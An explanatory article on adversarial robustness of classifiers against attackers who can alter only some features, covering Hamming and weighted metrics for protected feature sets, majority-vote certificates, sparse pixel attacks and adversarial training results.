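# Adversarial Robustness When Only Some Features Can Be Altered: Protected Features, Redundancy and Majority Votes

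## What does it mean for an attacker to change only some features?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an e-mail as spam or not spam, or match a photograph of a road sign to a sign in the highway code. In machine learning, the rule for doing this isn't written by hand. A learning algorithm derives it from training data, a collection of inputs whose correct classes are already known, and the classifier is then used on new inputs. Each input consists of features, such as the pixels of an image, the columns of a table of bank records, or the readings of separate instruments in a factory. Let n be the number of features.

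Researchers in adversarial robustness study how well classifiers hold up when someone tampers with their inputs. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters an input so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes this from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training stage. NIST starts its history of evasion with theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to compute such alterations efficiently for neural networks, among other models. In one well-known attack, black and white stickers on road signs covered a small part of the sign and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

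Many real attackers can change some features but not others. If the features they can't change carry the same information as the ones they can, a classifier may still get the answer right, for instance by taking a vote.

Suppose a water plant needs to know whether a certain valve is open. Five sensors watch the valve, and each reports 1 for open or 0 for closed, so n = 5. An attacker controls one or two of the sensors and can make them report anything. The threat model in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), written for a water-treatment testbed, includes an intruder who breaks into the link between sensors and controllers and falsifies readings remotely. Let f be the number of features the attacker can alter, and let T be the protected set, the n − f features the attacker cannot alter. With the valve open and every sensor correct, the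 input is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). An attacker who controls sensor 4 can change it to (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). A classifier that uses only sensor 4 then gives the wrong answer, while a majority vote over the five readings is still right, and would be right even with two false readings.

### Why the attacker needs a limit

An attacker who controls all five sensors can send the classifier (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) when the valve is open. Honest sensors send the same input when the valve is closed, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong in one of the two situations. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* that robust classification is an ill-defined task if the attacker may swap an input for a well-formed member of another class. Every analysis therefore gives the attacker a budget, which consists of a distance measure between inputs and a limit on how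 far an input may move.

Even a limited budget can be too generous if it permits changes that alter the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A classifier that still answered "3" would have been wrong. They made 100 altered digits of this kind, keeping the number of changed pixels low, and human labellers agreed on a new digit in 55% of cases. These results violate the assumption on which the usual budget for images rests, that no permitted change alters the true class.

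Sensors are different, since a valve stays open whatever its sensor reports. Similarly, fraud remains fraud however the criminal fills in the form. For this reason, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, count an altered record as a threat if it is feasible and within the attacker's means, even if its meaning has changed. In such cases, the attacker is limited by whether the unaltered features still carry enough information to identify the class.

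### A small change everywhere, or any change in a few places

Much of the literature developed around images, and it usually allows the attacker to change every pixel a little. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no feature may change by more than a small ε, so |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, where x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. The ℓ2 limit instead bounds the Euclidean distance between x and x′, which also lets the attacker change every feature.

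The alternative is to count the features in which two inputs differ. This count is called the Hamming distance or, for numerical inputs, the ℓ0 distance, written ‖x − x′‖₀. A budget of ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ f lets the attacker alter up to f features by any amount, and no others. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) draws this contrast and stresses how differently the two sets of permitted inputs are shaped. With f = 1, one permitted input may differ from x only in the first pixel and another only in the second, but the input halfway between them differs in both and exceeds the budget. The permitted set is therefore non-convex, and it is also unbounded when features have no upper or lower limit. Beliaev and colleagues conclude that most techniques from the earlier work do not apply.

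A change that fits within one budget may exceed the other. Brightening all 784 pixels of a small digit image by 1% is a tiny change in the ℓ∞ sense but the largest possible by count. Turning a single black pixel white changes only one pixel, but by the largest possible amount. A defence against one attacker may therefore do little against the other. *SparseFool* (2018) reports that training a network on examples altered slightly everywhere did not significantly improve its resistance to an attack that changes few pixels.

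A classifier may be able to have both kinds of protection. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features*, propose having classifiers vote, each using its own subset of the features. They argue that the vote can add tolerance of arbitrary changes to a few features if the algorithm that trains the voters already tolerates slight changes to every feature.

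### Tables, missing values and sensors

Pixels all have the same unit, so "a small change" has at least a rough meaning for them. A table may combine salary, age and marital status, which have no common unit. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that sees the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it, such as $200 and an Android phone. It is unclear whether a change to $201 is small, whether a change to $2,000 is large, and whether the size matters if the fraudster would gladly make the larger transaction. A change from Android to iPhone has no size. Counting altered features avoids these questions, because a changed device counts as one and so does a changed amount.

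Some evidence suggests that measuring changes by Euclidean distance distorts robustness tests on tabular data. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks on several datasets, including the census table Adult, where 99 of the 105 encoded features represent categories. With one exception, the attacks mostly changed numerical features and seldom categorical ones. A classifier can therefore pass such a test when most of its input has barely been tested. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, also argue that similarity measures from image research do not transfer to tables. Their testing tool combines a scaled Euclidean distance for numbers with the Hamming distance for categories.

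Software often stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the value that applies. Switching from one value to another then changes two positions, so the Hamming distance is 2 even though the attacker altered only one feature. If f is meant to be the number of table columns under attack, one has to count the columns as they were before this encoding.

Counting altered features, though, treats every feature as equally hard to change, and it treats a rise from $200 to $201 the same as a rise to $2,000. Weighted Hamming metrics, which give each feature its own weight, fix the first problem but not the second. Kireev and colleagues prefer to measure what an alteration costs the attacker, in money if possible.

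Counting altered features works well for missing values and broken equipment. A blank field or a sensor stuck at zero is an arbitrary change to one feature, whether or not anyone intended it. A guarantee that holds for the worst possible values of f features also holds for accidental ones. Mesterharm and colleagues see the main benefit of their methods in situations without an attacker, such as a self-driving car with a failing sensor.

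The assumption that an attacker can change only some features fits equally well when different parties supply different features. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, describe a network in which a separate sensor measures each feature. An attacker who takes over one sensor can set that feature to any value but cannot change the others. If the attacker also controlled the sensor during training, they could have falsified that feature in every training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd designed their defence to cover this as well as evasion.

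### What the defender knows about the altered features

Two false readings out of five can be a mild or a hard problem, depending on what the plant's engineers know before they train the classifier.

Sometimes the defender knows which features are exposed. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 report over an open radio link and the other three over a sealed cable. The protected set is then T = {3, 4, 5}, and the classifier can ignore sensors 1 and 2, though it loses whatever information they carried. Similarly, in credit scoring, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *TabularBench* that a loan applicant can alter only some of the features in the bank's model, and the bank's internal processing produces the rest. But a computed feature is protected only if the applicant can't alter its inputs. An applicant who overstates an income also changes any debt-to-income ratio that the bank derives from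 it. Relations between features can also help the defender, because a monitoring system can reject an application whose altered values contradict one another.

More often the engineers know, or assume, only how many features the attacker can change. If at most two of five sensors are false, there are 10 possible pairs, and the classifier has to be right for all of them. An engineer can check 10 pairs by hand, but there are more than 10¹⁸ ways to choose 8 pixels out of 784, so a defence needs an argument that covers them all at once. Mesterharm and colleagues allow the attacker to pick different features for each new input, so identifying the altered features once doesn't help with the next input. Döttling and colleagues study a related situation, where the attacker's limits become known only after training, and show that for some tasks this makes a robust classifier much larger.

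With images, the altered pixels must often also lie together, as they would if the attacker used a sticker. *CertMask* (2025) lets the attacker put arbitrary content in a rectangle of known size anywhere in the image. In *MRCert* (2026), the patch is a square and the pixels outside it stay unchanged. Fixing the shape helps the defender a great deal because it leaves far fewer sets of pixels to consider. A 5 by 5 square fits into a 28 by 28 image in 576 positions, but there are roughly 10⁴⁷ ways to choose any 25 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that for a single patch shape the number of possible attacks grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, which makes it practical to deal with every position.

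A defence that tolerates changes to any 25 pixels also tolerates every 5-by-5 patch, since a patch is one way of choosing 25 pixels. The converse is false, because a defence that tolerates every such patch may still fail when the 25 pixels are scattered across the image. Tolerating any 25 pixels is therefore harder than protecting against patches alone. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Hammoudeh and Lowd report a median guarantee of 12 pixels, about half of the 25 needed to cover a 5-by-5 patch.

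### Robustness against one attack, and robustness by proof

The most common way to measure robustness is to attack the classifier and see how often it still gives the right answer. Simonetto and colleagues did this for models that decide on loan requests. One of them, TabTransformer, had a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test inputs classified correctly) of 69.5%. Its accuracy fell to 7.9% under an attack called CAA, which could move each input only a limited Euclidean distance. After adversarial training, in which the model learns from correctly labeled attacked examples, its clean accuracy was 73.9% and its accuracy under the attack was 70.3%.

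That is a large improvement against CAA. A better attack with the same budget could only lower the 70.3% or leave it unchanged, and researchers do develop better attacks. *σ-zero* (2024) introduced a method for finding alterations of few features, and reported that it found more effective alterations than competing methods on every model and dataset tested. According to NIST, the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

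The other way is to use a certificate, which is a proof, for one input x, that the prediction stays the same for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ f, regardless of the attack used. The valve example is small enough to prove this by checking every case. Starting from five 1s and changing at most two readings, an attacker can produce 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 different inputs, counting the unaltered one. Each contains at least three 1s, so the majority vote is "open" for all 16. A test by attack would have tried only some of these inputs and found no change in the prediction.

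For larger inputs the proof has to come from the structure of the classifier. Hammoudeh and Lowd obtain certificates by counting votes, and these hold with certainty. Methods that rely on random sampling give guarantees that hold with probability at least 1 − α, for some small α. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and can certify for the stated f.

A proof gives a lower bound on how many features an attacker must change, and a successful attack gives an upper bound, but the two can be far apart. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, repeatedly hide a random part of the pixels and take the most common answer. On MNIST, their median certificate was 8 pixels, while the median under actual attacks was 31. The gap may mean that the proof is cautious or that the attacks were poor, and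 we can't tell which from these two numbers alone.

A certificate guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same after the alteration, which doesn't make the answer right. Tramèr and colleagues examined a model with certificates for 87% of the MNIST test digits under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. When they altered digits by hand within that budget, the model agreed with human labellers on 12% of them. The same problem arises with a few-pixel budget. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, so a classifier whose answer stayed the same under any 31 pixel changes would give the wrong answer on the altered image.

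## How can a distance measure state which features are protected?

A limit of f altered features restricts how many features the attacker can change but not which ones. In the water plant with its two radio sensors and three cabled ones, the limit f = 2 also allows for false readings from sensors 4 and 5, which the attacker can't reach. The engineers could list the protected sensors as T = {3, 4, 5}, but to use definitions and theorems stated in terms of a distance, they have to express that list as a distance. Döttling and colleagues do this by making changes to some features add more distance than changes to others.

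### Giving each feature a price

Written as a formula, the ordinary Hamming distance is:

Δ(x, x′) = Σᵢ 1[xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they agree.

A weighted Hamming metric gives each feature a weight wᵢ > 0 and adds up the weights of the features that differ:

Δ_w(x, x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ]

A distance is a metric if it is zero between identical inputs and positive between different ones, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, Δ_w(x, z) ≤ Δ_w(x, y) + Δ_w(y, z). Δ_w meets the first condition because identical inputs differ in no feature, and inputs that differ anywhere are at least the smallest weight apart. It is the same in both directions because swapping the inputs doesn't change which features differ. For the triangle inequality, take one feature at a time. If x and z agree on it, it adds nothing to the left side.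 If they differ, its weight appears once on the left and at least once on the right, because y can't agree with both. Summing over all features gives the inequality.

The weights have to be positive because a weight of 0 would put two different inputs at distance 0. An earlier paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), measures an attacker's cost as a weighted distance from the input the attacker would most like to send, such as a particular spam message. It allows a weight of 0 for features the attacker doesn't care about and an infinite weight for features that must stay exactly as the attacker wants them. An infinite weight would also protect a feature, since no finite budget covers a change to it, but finite weights are enough.

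### A metric for one protected set

For a protected set T, Döttling and colleagues define the metric Δ_T by the weights

wᵢ = 1 if i is in T, and wᵢ = 1/n otherwise.

The attacker may turn x into x′ if Δ_T(x, x′) < 1. Fixing the budget at 1 loses no generality, because rescaling the weights has the same effect as changing the budget.

Changing one protected feature adds 1 to the distance, which puts the input outside the attacker's budget. Changing all f alterable features adds f/n in total, which is less than 1 as long as T contains at least one feature. The attacker can therefore reach exactly the inputs that agree with x on every feature in T.

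With T = {3, 4, 5}, the five sensors have weights 1/5, 1/5, 1, 1 and 1. Falsifying both radio sensors changes the input by a distance of 2/5, falsifying sensor 3 alone changes it by 1, and falsifying all three sensors changes it by 7/5. If the valve is open and every sensor is correct, the attacker can send only (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 1, 1, 1).

The inequality must be strict, because under a budget of Δ_T ≤ 1 the attacker could falsify sensor 3 if it altered nothing else. Any weight below 1/f would work in place of 1/n, but 1/n works for every non-empty T, whatever its size. The size of a distance means little as long as it is below 1. An input at distance 2/5 isn't twice as dangerous as one at 1/5, because the attacker can send either.

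Under Δ_T, an attacker gains nothing by altering an input repeatedly. If x′ agrees with x on T, and x″ agrees with x′ on T, then x″ agrees with x on T, so the attacker could have reached x″ in one step. If the limit were instead any two features per round, two rounds could change four.

In the 2020 paper, the index on the metrics sometimes denotes the protected features and sometimes the alterable ones. In the main text, and in the parts of the appendix that construct robust classifiers, T is the protected set. Where the appendix defines the learning task, it indexes the metrics by a set I of features that the attacker can alter, and in the final proof the attacker sets T equal to the set J of altered features. If {1, 2} is the protected set, the attacker controls three of the five sensors and can outvote the rest, but if {1, 2} is the alterable set, the majority vote is safe. The letter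 k also changes meaning, from the number of protected features to the number of alterable ones.

### An attacker who may pick any f features

A weighted Hamming metric can also express the ordinary limit of f changes. Suppose every feature has weight 1/(f + 1) and the total weight of the changed features must stay below 1. The attacker can then change f features, whose weights add up to f/(f + 1), but not f + 1 features, whose weights add up to exactly 1. With five sensors and f = 2, each sensor has weight 1/3, so the attacker can falsify any two readings but not three.

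One can also build this limit from the metrics Δ_T. Döttling and colleagues use a family of them, one for each set T of a given size. The ball around x under a metric is the set of inputs that an attacker can reach from x. The union of the balls for all sets T of size n − f is the set of inputs that differ from x in at most f features, which is the Hamming ball of radius f.

For the proof, first suppose x′ is in the ball of some Δ_T. Then x′ differs from x only outside T, and only f features are outside T, so at most f features differ. Conversely, suppose x′ differs from x in at most f features. Then at least n − f features are unchanged. If T consists of n − f of these, x′ lies in the ball of Δ_T.

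For the five sensors with f = 2, there are 10 sets T of size 3, and each ball contains 4 inputs, which makes 40 counting repeats. The unaltered input lies in all 10 balls, each of the 5 inputs with one false reading lies in 4 balls, and each of the 10 inputs with two false readings lies in one, which gives 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. The balls therefore contain 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 different inputs, the same 16 as in the earlier check of the majority vote.

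So a certificate for any f altered features is equivalent to a certificate for every Δ_T in the family, provided the same classifier is correct for all of them. Ten classifiers, each robust for one T, wouldn't be enough if the engineers didn't know which one to use.

### Weights in between

Weights between the two extremes can express that some features are harder to change than others but still within reach. Suppose each radio sensor has weight 0.3, the cabled sensors 3 and 4 each have weight 0.6 because the attacker has to open a cable duct to falsify them, and sensor 5 has weight 1 because it is in a locked room. The attacker can then falsify both radio sensors (total weight 0.6), or one radio sensor and one cabled sensor (0.9). Falsifying both cabled sensors, or both radio sensors and a cabled one, would bring the total to 1.2, which is too much. The attacker can never change sensor 5.

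These weights can be imprecise as long as the same combinations of sensors add up to less than 1. Raising a radio sensor's weight from 0.3 to 0.35 doesn't change which combinations the attacker can alter. Raising it to 0.4 does, because one radio sensor and one cabled sensor then add up to 1, so the attacker can no longer alter both.

If the cost of changing each feature is known in money, dividing it by the attacker's total budget gives the feature's weight. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* gives the example of a spammer who finds some words harder to give up than others, especially the web address the message advertises. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) sorts features into four grades, from negligible to high cost, and assigns a cost to each unit of change. If the attacker may move a low-cost feature twice as far as a medium-cost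 one, the low-cost feature gets half the weight.

The same work scores increases and decreases separately. This makes sense for malware, where an attacker can often add material to a file but can't remove anything without breaking the program. The resulting distance measure isn't a metric, because the distance from x to x′ can be greater than the distance from x′ to x. A certificate can still use it, because a certificate needs only a set of permitted inputs around x, which an asymmetric measure also defines.

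But weights can't describe every attacker. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 share one link, sensors 3 and 4 share another, and the attacker can break into either link but not both. To allow each pair on a shared link, we need w₁ + w₂ < 1 and w₃ + w₄ < 1, so the four weights must add up to less than 2. To rule out pairs with one sensor from each link, we need w₁ + w₃ ≥ 1 and w₂ + w₄ ≥ 1, so they must add up to at least 2. No weights satisfy both requirements.

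Two metrics from the Δ_T family solve the problem, one with T = {3, 4, 5} and one with T = {1, 2, 5}. The attacker picks one and stays within its budget. Any list of feature sets that an attacker might control can be written this way, with one Δ_T for each set. For a sticker on an image, the list has one set for each position of the sticker.

### When does the attacker choose?

A family of metrics leaves open who picks T and at what moment. The answer determines what the classifier must be able to do.

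If the set T of protected features is fixed before training and the learning algorithm knows it, the classifier can ignore every feature outside T. A perfectly robust classifier then exists exactly when no two inputs from different classes agree on all of T, so one protected feature that reveals the class is enough. Döttling and colleagues study an artificial task in which every feature contains a copy of the class encrypted with its own key. A learning algorithm that knows T picks one protected feature and gives the classifier only the key for that feature.

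If the attacker picks T after training, the classifier can't rely on any one feature, since the attacker may alter that one. It then matters a great deal whether the classifier is given T along with the input. If the attacker controls three of the five valve sensors, a classifier that is given T can read the answer from either of the other two. Without T, a majority vote gives the wrong answer because the three altered sensors outvote the two unaltered ones.

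In Döttling and colleagues' setting, the attacker picks T after sending the classifier many test inputs to find out which features it depends on. They note that a learner could avoid this difficulty by storing all its training data and retraining once T is known. They therefore limit the size of the model, which makes a late choice of T harder to defend against.

The attacker may also choose T anew for each input, as Mesterharm and colleagues allow. For a fixed classifier that must never be wrong, this is no harder than when T stays the same, because in both cases the classifier must be right on every input for every possible T. The two problems differ when some errors are acceptable. Suppose there are ten features, the attacker can change one, and each input has exactly one weak feature, whose alteration flips the classifier's answer. If each feature is the weak one for a tenth of the inputs,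 an attacker who must always change the same feature fools the classifier on 10% of inputs, while an attacker who can choose each time fools it on all of them. The problems also differ if the defender can work out T from earlier inputs, which helps only if T stays the same.

According to *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), some existing defences use a description of the permitted changes only in training, while others, such as randomized smoothing (which adds random noise to the input before classifying it), also need it to make predictions. The paper studies learners that have no such description and must learn about the permitted changes by interacting with an attacker.

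Experiments on late choices mostly vary the size or type of the alteration rather than the set of protected features. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains image classifiers against an ℓ∞ limit and then tests them on 23 types of alteration, on the grounds that real systems will meet types unknown at training time. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains a single network that takes the assumed attack size as a setting. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this network did better than networks trained separately for each size in every comparison where the assumed and real sizes differed. This suggests that one model can cover a range of attack sizes. The approach may not work for a range of protected sets, because a larger ε permits every alteration that a smaller one does, while two different sets T of equal size permit different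 alterations.

### Unequal limits on numerical features

Weighted Hamming metrics don't measure how far a feature moves. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) limits this distance as well and lets the limit vary between features. It replaces the usual budget ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ = x′ − x is the alteration and Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, feature i can move by at most ε/Ωᵢᵢ, so a protected feature is the limiting case as Ωᵢᵢ → ∞. The paper also uses a mask that rules out changes to certain features, which is Δ_T with a limit on the size of the other changes.

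The appendix to *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* illustrates the idea with two features. The attacker can move the first by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 0.8. Training against a limit of 0.5 in all directions leaves part of the second feature's range undefended. Training against 0.8 in all directions makes the permitted regions of the two classes overlap along the first feature, and the classifier loses accuracy on unaltered inputs. Setting a separate limit for each feature avoids both problems.

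Nonzero off-diagonal entries in Ω let the distance also reflect relations between features. In a German credit dataset, larger loans tend to have longer durations (the correlation is 0.62). If Ω is derived from such correlations, raising both the amount and the duration counts as a smaller change than raising the amount and shortening the duration. The resulting distance is called the Mahalanobis distance.

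Erdemir and colleagues tested their method on malware. Their Windows dataset, EMBER, describes each program file by 2,381 features. The attacks added bytes to a malicious file without changing what it does, which changed only three groups of features: two histograms of byte values, with 256 features each, and information about the file's sections. The masked version of the defence trained only against changes to those groups. At similar average sizes of alteration, every version with unequal limits detected more of the altered malware than the version with equal limits. A Mahalanobis version based on harmless files came closest to the masked version at all but the largest size. This is encouraging because the Mahalanobis version needs only the data, while the mask requires knowing which features the attacker can change.

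On PDF malware, the attack could add, remove and swap parts of the file. A network with ordinary training caught 11.1% of the altered files. Adversarial training with equal limits raised this to 87.4%, and the Mahalanobis version raised it to 92.9%. Their clean accuracy was 97.6% and 97.8%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training itself, and using the Mahalanobis version instead of equal limits added 5.5 percentage points.

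Two of their other versions set the limits by how strongly each feature is related to the class, allowing the largest changes to the most informative features. These limits describe the data and give little information about what an attacker can alter, so an engineer who reads Ω as a measure of how hard each feature is to change would be misled. Even so, training with unequal limits helped against attacks that don't follow those limits. In a test on Twitter spam, the Mahalanobis version caught 72.9% of inputs altered by JSMA, an attack that concentrates on a few features, compared with 52.9% for equal limits at the same training budget.

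They also adapted a method of proof to unequal limits. For a network trained with equal limits, the method certified 34.7% of 1,000 spam accounts under an equal limit and 80.2% under the Mahalanobis limit. The two figures refer to different sets of permitted alterations, so the higher figure doesn't show that the network is safer against the same attacker.

### Harmless and class-changing edits at the same distance

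Someone has to decide which changes each of these measures permits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the choice of norm and radius as a modelling assumption, and warns against seeing it as a full theory of what looks similar. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) go further in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, arguing that the standard ℓp norms can't separate harmless edits from edits that change the true class.

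Their example is a photograph of a rose hip and four altered versions of it. Three of these, made with noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation, still show a rose hip, but the fourth shows something else. The largest change to any pixel is 240 out of 255 brightness levels in all four, so an ℓ∞ limit can't exclude the fourth edit without also excluding the three harmless ones. If the limit permits all four, a classifier that resists them will call the fourth picture a rose hip.

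Their alternative, projected displacement, measures how far an edit moves an image towards other classes. It takes the directions from the image x to training images of other classes, using 50 representative images per class. For each direction, it calculates how far the edit moves x, as a fraction of half the distance to the other image. The threat is the largest of these fractions. The class-changing edit scores 3.16, against 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for blur and 0.38 for saturation. The ranking is right, but the blur scores above 1, the value that Muthukumar and colleagues use elsewhere to separate low threat from high.

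They point out that a weighted norm can treat directions differently but has to apply the same rule to every input. The same is true of Δ_T, because T doesn't depend on x. This is a weakness for handwritten digits, because the pixels that distinguish a 3 from a 5 aren't the ones that distinguish a 1 from a 7. One of their variants comes close to a protected set that changes with the image. It uses software to outline the main object and counts only changes inside the outline. The measured distance for an edit confined to the background then drops from 1.4 to 0, and the distance for an edit confined to the object rises from 0.68 to 1.78. The attacker can therefore change the background freely but can change the object only by a limited amount.

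Muthukumar and colleagues also re-tested six image classifiers from a public robustness ranking, allowing only edits within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 that also had a low projected displacement. The best model's accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32%, and the lowest-ranked model's rose from 4% to 17%, which moved it up one place. Some rise was to be expected because the second condition only takes options away from the attacker. They also used a standard attack and moved its results back into the permitted set, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for the new measure often give lower accuracy.

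The argument assumes that every input has one true class, which an edit either preserves or changes. This is reasonable for photographs but not for the valve, where the same five readings can be genuine or false. The engineers have to get T from the plant's wiring, however much training data they have.

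## How badly do ordinary classifiers fail when only a few features change?

Some classifiers give a wrong answer after a change to one feature, while others withstand changes to dozens. A linear classifier shows where the difference comes from, because its answer depends on a simple sum. It computes a score

s(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b

and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The learning algorithm sets the coefficients aᵢ, which have nothing to do with the weights wᵢ of a Hamming metric. If an attacker changes some features by amounts δᵢ, the score moves by the sum of aᵢδᵢ over those features.

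When a feature has no upper or lower limit and its coefficient aᵢ is nonzero, an attacker can flip the answer by altering that feature alone. Changing it by −s(x)/aᵢ brings the score to zero, and a slightly larger change flips the answer. The amount of a bank transfer has almost no limit. A pixel's brightness has to stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker needs either many pixels or pixels with large coefficients.

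Suppose an input has 100 features between 0 and 1, all at 0.5, and two linear classifiers both give it a score of 1. The first has a coefficient of 0.1 for every feature. The second has a coefficient of 1 for ten features and 0 for the other 90. An attacker who lowers every feature by ε reduces either score by 10ε, so both scores become negative and both classifiers fail once ε exceeds 0.1. They are therefore equally robust by the ℓ∞ measure, but not against an attacker who sets a few features to 0. Each altered feature lowers the first score by only 0.05, so the first classifier fails after 21 changes. Altering any of the ten features the second classifier uses lowers its score by 0.5, so it fails after three.

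The majority vote over five valve sensors is also a linear classifier, with the score x₁ + … + x₅ − 2.5. When the valve is open and all sensors are correct, the score is 2.5, and each false reading lowers it by 1. If the plant averaged five flow meters without limiting their readings, one false reading could shift the average by any amount.

### An attacker who gets a random share of the input

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured how an attacker's success depends on the share of the input they can alter. For each test image, they picked a random set of input values (a colour pixel counts as three) and let the attack change only those. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever the change exceeds a budget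 ε. They varied the size of the set and ε, using a small network for MNIST and larger ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs).

With ε held fixed, success dropped significantly only when the attacker could alter less than about 10% of the values. Protecting a random half of the input therefore did little to stop these attacks. The two quantities also combined in a simple way. For an ℓp limit with p > 1, the success rate depended almost entirely on the single number

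ε · (f/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the ℓ∞ limit, q = 1, so an attacker who can alter a tenth of the values needs a limit ten times as large to do as well as one who can alter them all. For the ℓ2 limit, q = 2, so the same attacker needs a limit only about 3.2 times as large.

The formula follows from the linear classifier. Under an ℓp limit of ε, the furthest an attacker can move the score is ε · (Σ|aᵢ|^q)^(1/q), summing over the alterable features. If those are a random f of the n features, the sum is on average f/n of its value for all n, and taking the q-th root gives the factor (f/n)^(1/q). Godfrey and colleagues see the close fit as support for the view that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. The fit is worse for the ℓ1 limit, which bounds the sum of all the changes. Under that limit, the formula implies that the share of alterable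 features has no effect.

These results are about randomly chosen features, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker can probably do better by choosing particular ones. The difference can be large. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values at the usual size, and 20 pixels account for 60 of them. By the formula, changing 60 random values with ε = 1, the full range of brightness, is equivalent to changing every value by 0.0004, or about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. But when an attack described in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) chose which 20 pixels to change, an ordinary ImageNet network classified only 17.2% of images correctly.

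### Attacks that choose their own pixels

Finding the right pixels is hard because a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 of them, and there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20. Early methods ranked pixels by their apparent influence on the answer. The one-pixel attack used evolutionary search, which keeps the better candidates and varies them. Sparse-RS, from 2022, uses random search. It starts with a random set of pixels, swaps some for others with random extreme colours, and keeps the new version only if it brings the classifier closer to an error.

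Such a blind search works because the pixels' effects roughly add up, as in a linear score. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* analyses a simplified case with 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful to the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful. A random search that keeps only the swaps that help needs about 300 steps. If it kept every swap, it would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps.

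The attack proposed in the same work, GRS, also uses the gradient, which estimates how the score responds to small changes in each pixel. GRS uses it to propose which pixels to swap and what colours to give them, but keeps a swap only if the classifier's actual output gets worse. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 6.0% with five altered pixels and 0.1% with ten. The ImageNet network that kept 17.2% accuracy with 20 altered pixels kept 3.3% with 50 and 0.9% with 100 (0.2% of the image).

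*σ-zero* instead looks for the smallest number of changes needed to fool the classifier, counting each colour value separately. The median was five values for an ordinary ImageNet network. For four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist other kinds of attack, the medians ranged from 11 to 32 out of 3,072 values. Images the network already misclassifies count as needing no changes, which lowers the median. This may be why one ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a median of three, lower than the ordinary network's.

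### Does training against small changes help?

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, tested networks with different kinds of adversarial training against attacks that alter 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. They combined three attack runs, two using gradients and one using Sparse-RS, and counted the network as failing on an image if any run succeeded.

| Type of change used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with 20 altered pixels |
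|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Small change to every pixel (ℓ∞) | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Limited Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Limited sum of changes (ℓ1) | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Any change to a few pixels (ℓ0), sAT method | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Any change to a few pixels (ℓ0), sTRADES method | 89.8% | 61.7% |

Training against small changes across the whole image helps a little, but the networks still misclassify most images under attack. The newer GRS attack gives similar results, leaving nine networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks with 3.1% to 11.8% accuracy. The benefit is less clear on ImageNet. With 20 altered pixels, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 17.2% accuracy, and two networks of the same design trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 20.3% and 16.9%. A fourth network, XCiT-S12, kept 44.6%, but it has a different architecture, so its training may not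 be the reason.

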